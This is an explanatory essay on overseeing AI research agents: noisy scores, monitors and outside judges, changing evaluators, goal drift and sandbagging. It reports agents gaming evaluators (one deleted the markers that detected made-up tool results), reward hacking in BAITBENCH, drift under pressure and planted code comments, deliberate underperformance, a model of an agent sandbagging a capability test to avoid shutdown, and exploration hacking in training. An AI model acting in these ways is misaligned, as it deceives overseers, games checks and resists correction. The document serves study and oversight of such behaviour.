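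In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues generated 100 sets of written instructions, some with true success rates well above the average. But a single test run picked the better of two sets only 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether these results apply to the data-processing program. They may not, since a search can easily rerun ordinary code and get nearly the same score.

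The best candidates from a search don't always score lower on a second test. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used two search methods to find reward formulas for training a simulated agent. On fresh random seeds, the scores of the three finalists from CMA-ES fell by between 0.096 and 0.179, while those of the three from random search rose by between 0.022 and 0.108. The winner's curse could explain the losses but not the gains. The second test also used different seeds for each group, which may account for part of the pattern.

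Some research systems now try to correct for luck. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes one that estimates noise from repeated runs of the same code. It immediately accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations, but accepts a smaller one only if a rerun with a new seed also beats the incumbent. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) reruns its top few candidates on fresh seeds before promoting any of them. These checks are sensible, but stricter rules don't reliably improve results. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules, and none beat plain keep-or-revert over whole runs, partly because they also rejected real improvements.

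### Averages that hide damage

Repeated runs don't help if the score leaves out something that matters. Suppose the evaluator averages over ten kinds of input file. A new version gains 2 points on each of nine kinds and loses 10 on the tenth. Its overall score rises by 0.8, so keep-or-revert accepts it, although the program is now much slower for customers with the tenth kind of file.

*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) reports a real case in which an agent was improving the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. The agent could use inputs such as dryness, rainfall, temperature and plant growth, but it couldn't write rules for named regions, use latitude or longitude, or look up the answers.

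The existing model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. The obvious repair was to add a term that lowers the predictions, but that term can also lower them in boreal (northern) forest, which does burn. In one run, the agent produced two candidates with the same basic mechanism, one tuned more aggressively than the other.

| Candidate | Overall score | Change in boreal fidelity | Decision |
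|---|---|---|---|
| More aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Demoted |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

The overall score averages all the regions, so repairs elsewhere hid the loss in the boreal forest. The two candidates differ by only 0.0007 overall, which is within the noise, but by 0.082 in the boreal regions, which Srinivasan and Paragiri consider well above the noise. The run accepted the lower-scoring candidate because it kept most of the repairs without damaging the boreal regions.

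Srinivasan and Paragiri call this an "inversion" because the overall score ranks the wrong candidate first. That term is a little strong, since the gap was within the noise and a second test might have reversed the order. The result was closer to a tie than to a wrong ranking. It is still a good example of an accepted regression that needs no forecast of a later gain, because the lower-scoring candidate was already the better one.

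### The audit and the outside judge

The decision came from an audit that Srinivasan and Paragiri require for every serious candidate. The audit records where the candidate helps, where it harms, what it leaves unchanged and how each part of the score changed. It must also include a test of whether a permitted input, such as dryness, separates the places that got better from those that got worse. The candidate then gets one of five roles. The table gives examples of these roles for the data-processing program.

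| Role | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score winner | Has the best overall score but fails the check on separate parts | Scores 74 but is far slower on small files |
| Defended candidate | Holds up overall and on the separate parts | Scores 73 and is no slower on any kind of file |
| Tradeoff | Repairs one part and damages another | Scores 70, with faster large files and slower small ones |
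| Informative failure | Rules out a direction | Scores 62 and shows that a library can serve only one core |
| Rejected shortcut | Gets its score in a way that the task does not allow | Scores 90 by storing the answers to the test files |

A separate program, the monitor, starts and watches the research agent. When an evaluation has finished and the result files have stopped changing, the monitor sends a summary to a judge, another language model. The judge recommends a role and whether to step in. The monitor can then demote a candidate that the agent would have accepted, or restart a run that the agent had treated as finished.

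Srinivasan and Paragiri put the judge outside the agent because an agent that has spent hours raising a score is badly placed to notice that the score is wrong, and because written instructions can't do anything once the agent has stopped. They had already tried a demanding prompt that asked for regional checks, but an agent working from that prompt alone still damaged the boreal regions, even though it found a real mechanism.

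The clearest evidence comes from a single run. Other runs showed similar patterns, but the monitor did not complete its checks on all of them, and nobody has measured how often the judge changes a result. The judge used the same language model as the agent, so greater ability can't explain its decision. It might have decided well because it was separate from the agent, or because it was given a summary of the regional results. Giving the agent the same summary could help distinguish these explanations.

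### Removing an exploit

Suppose the agent noticed early on that the evaluator always uses the same files, and stored some of the answers in the program. Those answers don't help with customers' files, so the version that scored 70 would score only 58 on new files. The restructured version no longer contains the stored answers, and it scores 62 on both old and new files. The log shows a drop of 8 points, even though the program now scores 4 points higher on the kind of files customers have.

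This regression is justified even if the score never gets back to 70. Removing the stored answers improves the program immediately, so the overseer doesn't have to trust a plan or wait for a later improvement. A keep-or-revert rule would still reject the change. It would also require every later version to beat 70, which may be impossible without stored answers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an example in a side experiment. The language model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output without having run the tool, and Zhang and colleagues wanted the system to evolve agents that didn't do this. Their code added markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in text the model had written, the evaluator counted the tool use as made up. The highest possible score was 2.

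One lineage improved the record-keeping, began removing invented results, and reached 1.67. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The evaluator then had nothing to detect, but the model could still make up tool results. Going back from the 2 to the 1.67 would lower the score and would clearly be right. A strict keep-or-revert search could never do it, since no honest agent can score above 2. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when they left it visible.

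Agents often exploit flaws in an evaluator when they have the opportunity. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents small prediction problems with a planted shortcut. In one, the same users appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a user's past results instead of learning a general pattern. This raised the public score but failed on new users. Judges classed 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the task is meant to achieve. A rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Asking the agents to judge the validity of each experiment made no clear difference.

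Those numbers don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every task contained bait. Half the runs also had no rule about validity, and an agent told only to raise the public score could reasonably claim to have followed its instructions. The 54.0% is harder to excuse, and six of the seven agents showed they recognized the problem in most of the runs where they exploited it.

Selecting for a score doesn't always encourage more cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested one self-improving lineage on 38 programming cases that had not been used to select the agents. The first agent cheated in 55% of cases, a later one in 39% and a still later one in 32%. A human-designed agent cheated in 39%. The sample is small, but a rising score is not enough to show that an agent has learned to cheat.

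Zeng and colleagues examined the biggest improvements that earlier work had reported on twelve benchmarks. In many cases, adding one sentence to the original instructions reproduced most of the gain, often because the sentence told the agent which answer format the grader would accept. When they repaired the evaluators that had such shortcuts and scored the same agents again, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

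### When the evaluator changes

Repairing an evaluator makes its new scores no longer comparable with the old ones. If the old evaluator gave a version 70 and a stricter one gives its successor 62, the successor may be worse, equal or better, because the drop may come only from the stricter scoring.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which this happens regularly. The system extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine by letting some evaluators evolve along with the agents they score. For example, one agent writes research papers and another reviews them. The name refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

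The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. Freeze the current reviewer and use it to score every writer during the epoch.
2. Meanwhile, evolve other reviewers and test them on papers for which the human decision to accept or reject is known.
3. At the end of the epoch, replace the reviewer if another has a better record on those papers.
4. Erase every score that depended on the old reviewer, and start the next epoch.

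Step 3 uses a cautious estimate of each reviewer's accuracy, so that a lucky reviewer doesn't win easily. For a reviewer with s right answers and f wrong ones, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. A reviewer with 8 right answers out of 10 gets about 0.53. One with 75 out of 100 gets about 0.67, although its raw accuracy is lower.

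The writers' measured performance often drops after a reviewer is replaced and then climbs again, even when the writers have not changed. The drop can be large. Iacob and colleagues gave 100 papers by the same writer to four reviewers, which accepted 2%, 29%, 43% and 81% of them. An overseer who saw only a fall from 81% to 29% might conclude that the writer had become much worse.

Scoring the old version again with the new evaluator shows whether a lower score comes from a worse program or a stricter test. If the stricter test gives the old program 60 and the new one 62, the change was an improvement. Rescoring everything each time the evaluator changes would take a lot of compute, so the Red Queen Gödel Machine rescores old agents only when the search returns to them, and it replaces the evaluator at increasingly long intervals. In a control run that kept the old scores, a new evaluator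 barely altered the ranking because the search still used scores from retired evaluators.

Leaving an evaluator unchanged also causes problems. By the end of a run with a fixed reviewer, all 75 of the writer's test papers were accepted, so the score could no longer distinguish a good paper from a better one. But a harsher reviewer isn't necessarily more accurate. Iacob and colleagues rewarded one for rejecting AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted. This reviewer treated human and AI papers more equally, but it agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, compared with 84% for a reviewer from before the change. Only the papers with known decisions give a constant measure across epochs. In their plain-language account, Iacob and colleagues insist that some such fixed standard has to remain, but they concede that it ties the evaluators to whatever it can measure.

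The system in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) handles changing evaluators differently. It scores every design under every evaluator it has created, turns the scores into ranks so that evaluators with different scales can be compared, and combines the ranks by a weighted vote. Evaluators that agree with the others get more weight, so one faulty evaluator has little influence. But if most evaluators share a mistake, the vote will reinforce it.

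### The danger of the excuse

All these faults are real, so an agent can cite any of them to explain away a lower score. It can call the 62 an unlucky run, point to a type of file that the new version processes faster, or say that an exploit inflated the 70. If the overseer accepts such explanations on the agent's word, no score can count against the agent. A claim that the evaluator is at fault therefore needs evidence that the agent did not produce.

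To deal with noise, the overseer can rerun both versions the same number of times, with the number fixed in advance. If the agent could instead rerun the new version until it did well and report only the best score, it would be selecting for luck again. Suppose the new version truly deserves a 66 and the noise is still 3 points. A single run then has about a 9% chance of scoring above 70, but the chance that at least one of ten runs does is about 60%.

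A claim about averages is more convincing if somebody named the important groups before the scores came in. With twenty kinds of file, a slower program will probably look faster on a few of them by chance. The boreal case is stronger because it was foreseeable that lowering the predicted fire might cause errors in places that do burn.

A claim that the old score came from an exploit is often the easiest to check. The overseer can run the old version on files the agent has never seen. If its score falls from 70 to 58 and the restructured version stays at 62, the agent was right. If the old version still scores 70, the agent needs a different explanation. If the evaluator needs repair, the overseer, not the agent, should repair it and then use it to score both versions.

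Asking another language model whether the excuse sounds plausible is a much weaker check. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, judges that read the full record of an agent's work picked the better of two candidates no more often than chance. The overseer should still welcome reports of a faulty evaluator, since the agent has often read the code more closely than anyone else. Such a report can help the overseer decide what to test, but the score should stand until the test is done.

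## How does drift differ from a planned regression?

Suppose the overseer has rerun both versions of the data-processing program and confirmed that the restructured one is slower, so the drop to 62 isn't an evaluator error. The agent may still have a good plan, or the work may have drifted away from what the company asked for, and the score can be the same in either case. In a planned regression, the agent expects the loss before it happens, can name the result that should end it, and keeps a version to return to if that result never comes. Drift has none of these features.

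Drift can start in three ways. The agent may wander because it accepts nearly every change. It may let the score fall a little at each step because it compares each version only with the previous one. Or it may begin to pursue a different goal.

### Wandering

A search can drift without anyone making a mistake. At a temperature of 20, the annealing rule would accept a 2-point drop about nine times in ten, so the score would hardly affect the search's direction. Most proposals don't help, so a search that accepts nearly all of them will tend to get worse or make no progress.

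The closest real example of drift is the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always continued from its latest working agent and hardly improved. The task stayed the same, but the search could not reject a bad change.

Simulated annealing also moves between solutions with little regard for score early in a run, but it does so by design, and the falling temperature ends this behavior whether or not the search has found anything useful.

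### Small losses that add up

Now suppose the rule allows each version to score up to 1% less than its parent. That sounds strict, but the losses compound:

lowest permitted score after n steps = starting score × 0.99ⁿ

After 50 steps, the rule permits a fall to 60.5% of the original score. If the limit is instead 1% below a fixed incumbent's score, the score can never fall by more than 1%. The table shows the lowest permitted scores for a program that starts at 70.

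| Steps | Limit set against the parent | Limit set against the fixed incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| 12 | 62.0 | 69.3 |
| 50 | 42.4 | 69.3 |
| 100 | 25.6 | 69.3 |

These are the worst permitted outcomes, not forecasts. But after twelve steps, the parent rule allows the same 8-point loss as the restructuring, without anyone having decided that an 8-point loss was justified.

Noise makes the individual losses hard to see. If repeated runs of one version have a standard deviation of 3 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.7-point drop requires nearly 300 runs of each version. Three runs of each version are enough to detect an 8-point gap between the current version and the original.

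Medical regulators face the same problem when a company keeps updating diagnostic software. They call it "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug may only have to be nearly as good as the last. In simulations, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that performance regularly decayed under simple approval rules with no guaranteed error rate. Two rules that limited the rate of wrong approvals controlled the decay and still let most good updates through. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that such guarantees can fail if the patient population changes over time, because the tests assume that the data come from the same source.

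A limit on how far the score may fall below the incumbent's works only while the incumbent stays fixed. If the agent can declare its latest version the new baseline, the losses compound again. The system by Zhang, Ji and colleagues gives each new direction its own lower baseline. It avoids this problem because every direction starts from the best candidate found so far.

The 1% limit would also forbid the restructuring, which lowers the score by 11%. A planned regression may therefore need a larger allowance than any single step of drift would use. It is still easier to oversee, because the whole loss is visible at once and has a stated purpose.

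### When the agent's goal changes

An agent can also drift by changing its goal. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models. It ends up working on benchmarks for prompt writing after a series of steps that each look reasonable.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured this kind of drift with a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions gave it one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 trading quarters, it received emails from unhappy investors and news of more profitable competitors. These messages argued for profit but never ordered the agent to change its goal. The main measure was:

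drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

If the agent invested 80% of its budget in line with the goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift was 0.2. The researchers counted negative drift as zero.

All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted to some degree. When the goal was profit and the messages argued for lower emissions, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent more forcefully to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift significantly.

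In a second test, which was closer to a planned regression, the agent had instructions to pursue profit temporarily as a step toward cutting emissions, then return to its original goal once the fund had met a target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost perfectly even after 64 quarters, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Claude 3.5 Haiku returned only partially, putting new money into the right companies but keeping many of the shares it should have sold. A coding agent might similarly resume the original task but leave temporary code from the detour in place.

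Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of drift. When they replaced the detour with meaningless filler of the same length, most drift scores were much lower, so the length of the history was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of strings. They concluded that agents tend to continue patterns in their own history, but most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

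### Newer models

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (without extended reasoning) mostly continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

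GPT-5.1 was the only model that also recovered reliably after inheriting a 32-quarter detour. Most of the others recognized the right goal but failed to sell the old shares. An agent that takes over a long regression may therefore inherit its predecessor's habits along with its code. The effect depends on the task, since most models recovered well when Menon and colleagues had them triage emergency-room patients.

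Coding agents can also pick up a competing goal from the files they work on. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models twelve programming tasks in a row and a standing rule to follow. In one condition, the rule was to skip repeated login checks for speed, but the code contained comments claiming that the checks were necessary for security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. The other two models rarely broke it. When the rule favored security and the comments favored speed, the agents drifted little.

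A drift score measures departure from instructions, not harm, so some people might prefer the agent that put the login checks back. But anyone who can edit the files could use the same kind of comment to steer the agent. In a separate test, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from protecting private data.

Leaving a constraint unstated can matter more than pressure to break it. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of agents doing small-business work, recorded violations in 2 of 15 runs when the instructions stated the constraints and in 13 when they did not. Every run under pressure showed drift in the agent's database queries, but only about one in seven showed it in the agent's actions. In some runs, the agent had collected several hundred contacts it was not allowed to use but had not yet written to them. An overseer of research should likewise check the experiments the agent is preparing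 as well as the candidates it has finished.

The most recent evidence comes from much longer tasks. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built video games from written specifications in runs that lasted hours and averaged about a thousand model calls. A language model reviewed a sample of operations from each run and judged whether they still served the task. It judged that 99.7% did for GPT-6.1 Sol, 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 96.1% for Kimi K3. Most of Kimi K3's failures were violations of instructions about how to work, such as starting to write code when asked only for a plan. Excluding those raises its rate to 99.3%.

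On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan in 100% of sampled operations in the first quarter of a run and 91.4% in the last. Nearly all of the unplanned work still served the goal, and much of it came from additions approved after the agent wrote the plan. Bai and colleagues therefore count this as adaptation instead of drift. An overseer who compared the work only with the original plan would have wrongly flagged it as drift.

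These results make it unlikely that the newest models simply forget a detailed goal during a long task. They are weaker evidence about research, where the goal is often a single question. Also, nobody in this experiment was pushing the agents toward a different goal. In the six-day research projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran with an older model, the agents kept working on their topics but lost track of the rules. They acknowledged the required exploration time at first but later ignored it, and both final papers exceeded the page limit.

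*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that a single drift score would combine. The goal may have disappeared from the text the agent is working with, or it may still be there but be applied to the wrong thing. In the running example, the agent might remember that it should make something faster but spend the night speeding up the test script.

### What the score leaves out

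Even an agent that keeps its goal can lose things the goal doesn't cover. Suppose the old program rejects damaged records. While building the blocks, the agent removes this check because it gets in the way, intending to restore it later. The evaluator's files contain no damaged records, so removing the check doesn't lower the score. The agent then writes the code that distributes the blocks, and the score rises to 78.

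The regression looks finished, but the check is still missing. While the score was low, the agent had a reason to keep working on speed. The score gives it no similar reason to restore the check, and restoring it might even slow the program down. The score of 78 also makes the overseer less likely to look for damage. A safety test or readable code can disappear in the same way during steady improvement, but a long regression involves many edits to unfinished code, and each is easy to excuse as temporary.

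Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured the decline in code quality when agents repeatedly extend their own programs. They gave 15 models 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, and hidden tests checked the program after every stage. One measure, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. Each function has a weight:

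weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the combined weight of the functions with more than 10 paths, divided by the weight of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, and four functions with 5 paths and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 160 and the small ones 25 each, so erosion is 160 / 260, or about 62%.

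Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. The pass rate on the main hidden tests for each stage's features fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%, so an overseer watching that number would have missed most of the decline. Asking the agents for better code made their initial code cleaner but didn't slow the later deterioration.

Programs usually get more complicated as they gain features, which explains some of the increase but probably not all of it, since the 473 human-written projects that Orlanski and colleagues used for comparison deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts. The experiment didn't include planned regressions, so it can't show whether agents lose more during a regression than during ordinary work. It does show that working code can become steadily harder to change, which would make the next restructuring more work.

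### Are open-ended searches too unpredictable to constrain?

An overseer who thinks of damaged records can add a test for them. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) concerns results that nobody anticipates. It discusses open-ended search, which keeps producing new things without working toward one fixed target. Novelty search is an early example.

Their argument starts from how little direct control the designer has. In an ordinary search, the designer wants an accurate program and rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the designer rewards something else, such as novelty or survival, and hopes that useful results will follow. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents may pursue yet another set of goals. Evolution, for example, favored reproduction and produced humans, who use birth control.

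Small early differences can also grow as later results build on earlier ones. The designer then can't predict what the search will produce, or how a constraint imposed at the start will affect it many generations later. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman conclude that creativity and control are in tension, and that open-ended search may be harder to make safe than search with a fixed target.

The paper gives evidence on both sides. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads damaged the ecosystem without solving the problem. The paper also concedes that open-ended searches may have large-scale regularities that designers could use. One way to find out would be to stop a search partway, continue it as several copies with different random seeds, and see how far apart they end up.

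*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) largely accepts the argument and adds that constraints which work early in a search may stop working as the system changes, so people have to keep updating them.

However, a search that is hard to predict isn't necessarily hard to constrain. Nobody can predict which programs a keep-or-revert search will produce, but if the evaluator is reliable, the working version can't score below the starting one. An overseer can therefore constrain what the search accepts without foreseeing what it will propose. The argument that unpredictability makes a search hard to constrain is much stronger for properties that nobody measures, because an acceptance rule can't protect them.

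Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful answer from a narrower setting in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*. Their agents researched how a simulated four-legged robot can avoid obstacles. An earlier system, modeled on Karpathy's loop, had drifted into polishing its current best result instead of testing ideas. In the new system, each experiment has a card with a prediction and the result that would disprove it, and nobody can change either once the experiment begins.

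The researchers ran the system twice, once with an added program that represented one researcher's preferences and once without it. Neither run went back to making small improvements to the leading solution. The agents recorded 39 of 54 completed experiments as failed predictions, including one that improved the score by 2.6 points when its card had required 3. But both runs used the cards, so the only evidence that the cards prevented drift is the contrast with the earlier system. The task also had a fixed evaluator, so it was far less open-ended than the searches Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman had in mind.

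### Telling drift from a change of mind

According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), no standard test for goal drift exists yet, partly because useful flexibility is hard to distinguish from drift. Four signs can help an overseer spot drift, but an agent may also show any of them because it has honestly changed its mind, as good researchers do.

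Drift is most obvious when the goal changes after the results arrive. In the running example, the agent might respond to a score of 62 by saying its real aim was cleaner code. One of the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did something similar when it gave up building a detector for changes in data and argued that no such detector could work. However, the agent reported its failures openly, and it had no option under its instructions to stop without producing a paper.

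A change of goal can be right. If an agent plans to speed up a program by using more processor cores, then finds that the program spends most of its time waiting for a slow disk, it should say that more cores won't help and propose work on the disk instead. An honest agent also records that the first plan failed and asks before starting the second. The change becomes drift when the agent describes the new goal as if it had been the original one.

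A moving deadline is also suspicious, because an agent that can always have ten more experiments never has to admit failure. But Kirgis and colleagues gave both of their agents an extra 24 hours. The agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated below the bar for acceptance, along with lists of what they would do next, and the researchers wanted to see the best the agents could do. Both papers still failed, but the extension was reasonable because the people in charge granted it for a fixed time and knew how the work stood.

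The third sign is a series of changes that don't serve one hypothesis. If the agent regroups the records, then renames the functions, then rewrites the error messages, it is probably no longer testing whether blocks make the program faster. This sign can mislead an overseer who reads only the list of changes. In the robot project, one line of work altered the training objective, then enlarged the network, then replaced the training data. The first two experiments failed.

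According to the agents' analysis, the first change had made the robot respond less to obstacles, and the second failed because the robot was learning from a teacher that hardly ever showed the right response. The teacher could turn but never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded moments. New data from a teacher that could sidestep and brake raised the score to 90.96, compared with 78.72 for the original version, and produced the best trained controller in either run. Each experiment followed from what the last one had revealed, and an overseer could check that by reading the cards in order.

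Finally, a drifting agent may not save a version it can return to. Someone who expects a temporary loss has every reason to save the version that scored 70, and git makes this easy. A missing copy is therefore a bad sign, but there can be a good reason for it. For example, if the old program contains customers' passwords, the company may want every copy deleted. The agent should then save a version without the passwords, or at least record how to rebuild it.

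A saved copy of the version that scored 70 is weaker evidence of a plan, because git keeps old versions whether or not anyone means to use them. The agents that Yan and colleagues studied almost never went back to an approach they had abandoned. The overseer learns more by asking the agent, before the regression starts, what result would make it return to that version.

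## How does sandbagging differ from a failed experiment?

Unlike an agent that has lost track of its task, a sandbagging agent knows what the overseer wants and deliberately delivers less of it than it could. It can therefore pass every check for drift. It can state the goal correctly, save the version that scored 70, name in advance the result that would end the regression, and return to the saved version on time without having improved anything.

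A bad result counts as sandbagging only if the agent could have done better at the time and did worse on purpose. Suppose the restructured program still scores 62 after ten more experiments. If the agent tried to write the code that distributes the blocks and couldn't, the experiment failed. If it knew how to write that code and held it back, it was sandbagging.

Agents often fail without meaning to at things they are able to do, because the instructions confused them or because they stuck with an early idea for too long. An agent might also want a project to fail when it couldn't have made the project succeed anyway. Its score then accurately measures its ability, but the overseer would still want to know about the motive.

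A model can sandbag without a hostile motive. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that some models knowingly gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous biology to avoid spreading the information, which still made their scores misleading.

### Hiding an ability and holding back work

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sandbagging. The first is on tests of dangerous capabilities. For example, if a developer would restrict a model's release because it did well on a test of whether it could carry out a cyberattack, the model has a reason to do badly. The second is on work that matters for safety, such as reviewing code for security flaws, monitoring other AI systems, or alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A model that holds back on this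 work leaves a flaw in place or a method undeveloped.

Holding back on safety work can be harder to notice because there is often no answer key. Finke and colleagues set a task of finding security flaws in code, with a small model standing in for the overseer. The small model found about 91% of the easy flaws but only 8% of the hard ones, while the larger model it supervised could find about 71% of the hard ones. If the larger model reported only the easy flaws, the overseer would usually agree with its report.

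Current research on sandbagging goes back to *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024). *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that paper's main finding that leading models could do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. It adds that other work in 2024 found some leading models underperforming strategically without instructions to do so. Researchers have since shown that a model can keep underperforming through training meant to improve it, and that specialists can fail to tell sandbagging models from honest ones. They have also found that one correct example can sometimes restore a hidden ability.

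### Why an accepted regression can hide it

Under keep-or-revert, a sandbagging agent makes no progress, and somebody eventually asks why the score is flat. Accepting a regression removes this check, because the overseer has already agreed that the score may stay low. Scores of 62, 60 and 63 are all consistent with the plan, and no score can contradict it until the twentieth experiment, when the agent is supposed to reach 78. If it doesn't, the explanation comes from the agent, which also chose the plan, wrote the code and decided what to measure.

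In the honest version, the agent discovered on its fifteenth experiment that a software library could serve only one core at a time. A sandbagging agent could have read this in the library's documentation on the first day and proposed the plan because it knew the plan would fail. The log could look the same, with the same timing measurement, limit of twenty experiments and return to the version that scored 70. The agent's explanation that the library can serve only one core at a time would also be true. A reader couldn't tell from the log when the agent learned this, or whether it knew of another library that would have worked.

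The company in this example loses fifteen experiments. In alignment research the loss can be much larger, because people act on negative results. If an agent spends two weeks on a method for detecting deception in AI systems and reports that it doesn't work, the overseer may abandon the whole approach.

Agents that nobody suspects of sandbagging also write such reports. In the projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran, one agent did so when it gave up on its detector. A sandbagging agent can therefore easily pass off its work as ordinary bad research.

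### Why a rational agent might underperform

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) presents a mathematical model of an agent with a reason to do badly. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. In a survival bandit, the agent must also keep a running total from crossing a limit.

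In the model, an agent takes a test of dangerous capabilities with 50 tasks. Each answer scores between 0 and 90 points, with more points for more dangerous answers. The agent's own aims are dangerous, so scoring points serves them. If its total reaches a limit, the developer shuts it down, and it loses the points it has collected. Otherwise, the developer releases the agent, which can then do as it likes for a further T′ steps.

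On each task the agent chooses one of five actions:

| Action | Average score | Chance of scoring 0 | Chance of scoring 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4 | 1% | 75% |
| 2 | 54.9 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 53.0 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 25.0 | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 95% | 1% |

Once free, the agent will always choose action 1. At the start of the test, the value of its best plan is therefore:

value = expected points from the test + probability of surviving the test × T′ × 78.4

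The first term already subtracts any points the agent expects to lose in a shutdown. Suppose the limit is 200 points and T′ is 100. The free period is then worth 7,840 points, while the agent can keep fewer than 200 from the test. Raising its chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 78.4 points, as much as one turn with its favorite action. Choosing action 1 every time would take it past the limit after about three tasks.

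The best plan is therefore to choose action 5 most of the time. When Dyer and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, the agent could use its preferred action for roughly the first 5 to 10 tasks before it turned to weaker ones. This agent will underperform without being told to, and without valuing deception for its own sake, if it understands the rules and cares about what happens after the test.

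### A test that uses only the scores

Dyer and colleagues then asked whether an overseer who sees nothing but the scores could tell this agent from an incompetent one. Their test calculates a ratio:

ratio = probability of these scores from an incompetent agent / probability of these scores from a sandbagging agent

The incompetent agent always chooses action 5, and the sandbagging agent follows the best plan. The overseer starts by assuming that an agent is sandbagging, and concludes that it is incompetent only if its scores put the ratio above a set value.

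The score on each task multiplies the ratio by some factor. On a task where a sandbagging agent would choose action 1, a score of 90 has probability 0.75 under action 1 and 0.01 under action 5, so it divides the ratio by 75 and points strongly to sandbagging. A score of 0 multiplies the ratio by 95 and points strongly to incompetence. On a task where the sandbagging agent would also choose action 5, the two probabilities are equal and the score gives no information.

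The researchers simulated 10,000 runs of each kind of agent for each setting. With a limit of 500 points, the test separated the two kinds almost perfectly, however long the free period was. With a limit of 100, it was almost useless once the free period reached 100 steps. A strict limit pushes the sandbagging agent toward action 5 nearly from the start, so the two agents behave alike.

To apply the test, the overseer must know the probability of every score under every action, the limit the agent believes in, and how much freedom it expects afterwards. The test includes only one kind of honest agent, which always picks the weakest action, so a mediocre agent that always chose action 4 would fit neither description. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that the sandbagging agent makes no attempt to avoid this particular test. No language model took part in the simulations.

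The model also fits research work less well than it fits capability tests, because companies don't normally shut down a research agent for scoring too high. An agent that held back on the data-processing program would need some other motive. The ratio also leaves out how likely sandbagging was in the first place, which an overseer would have to weigh before concluding anything from a score history.

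### Exploration hacking

A model can also hold back during training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely in future. This training can only strengthen what the model tries. *Exploration hacking* means strategically changing what it tries to influence the result of training.

The method that Jang and colleagues used has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts:

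advantage = (score of this attempt − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0. The average is 0.125, so the successful attempt has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. If all eight score 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. This happens both when the model can't solve the problem and when it can but chooses not to.

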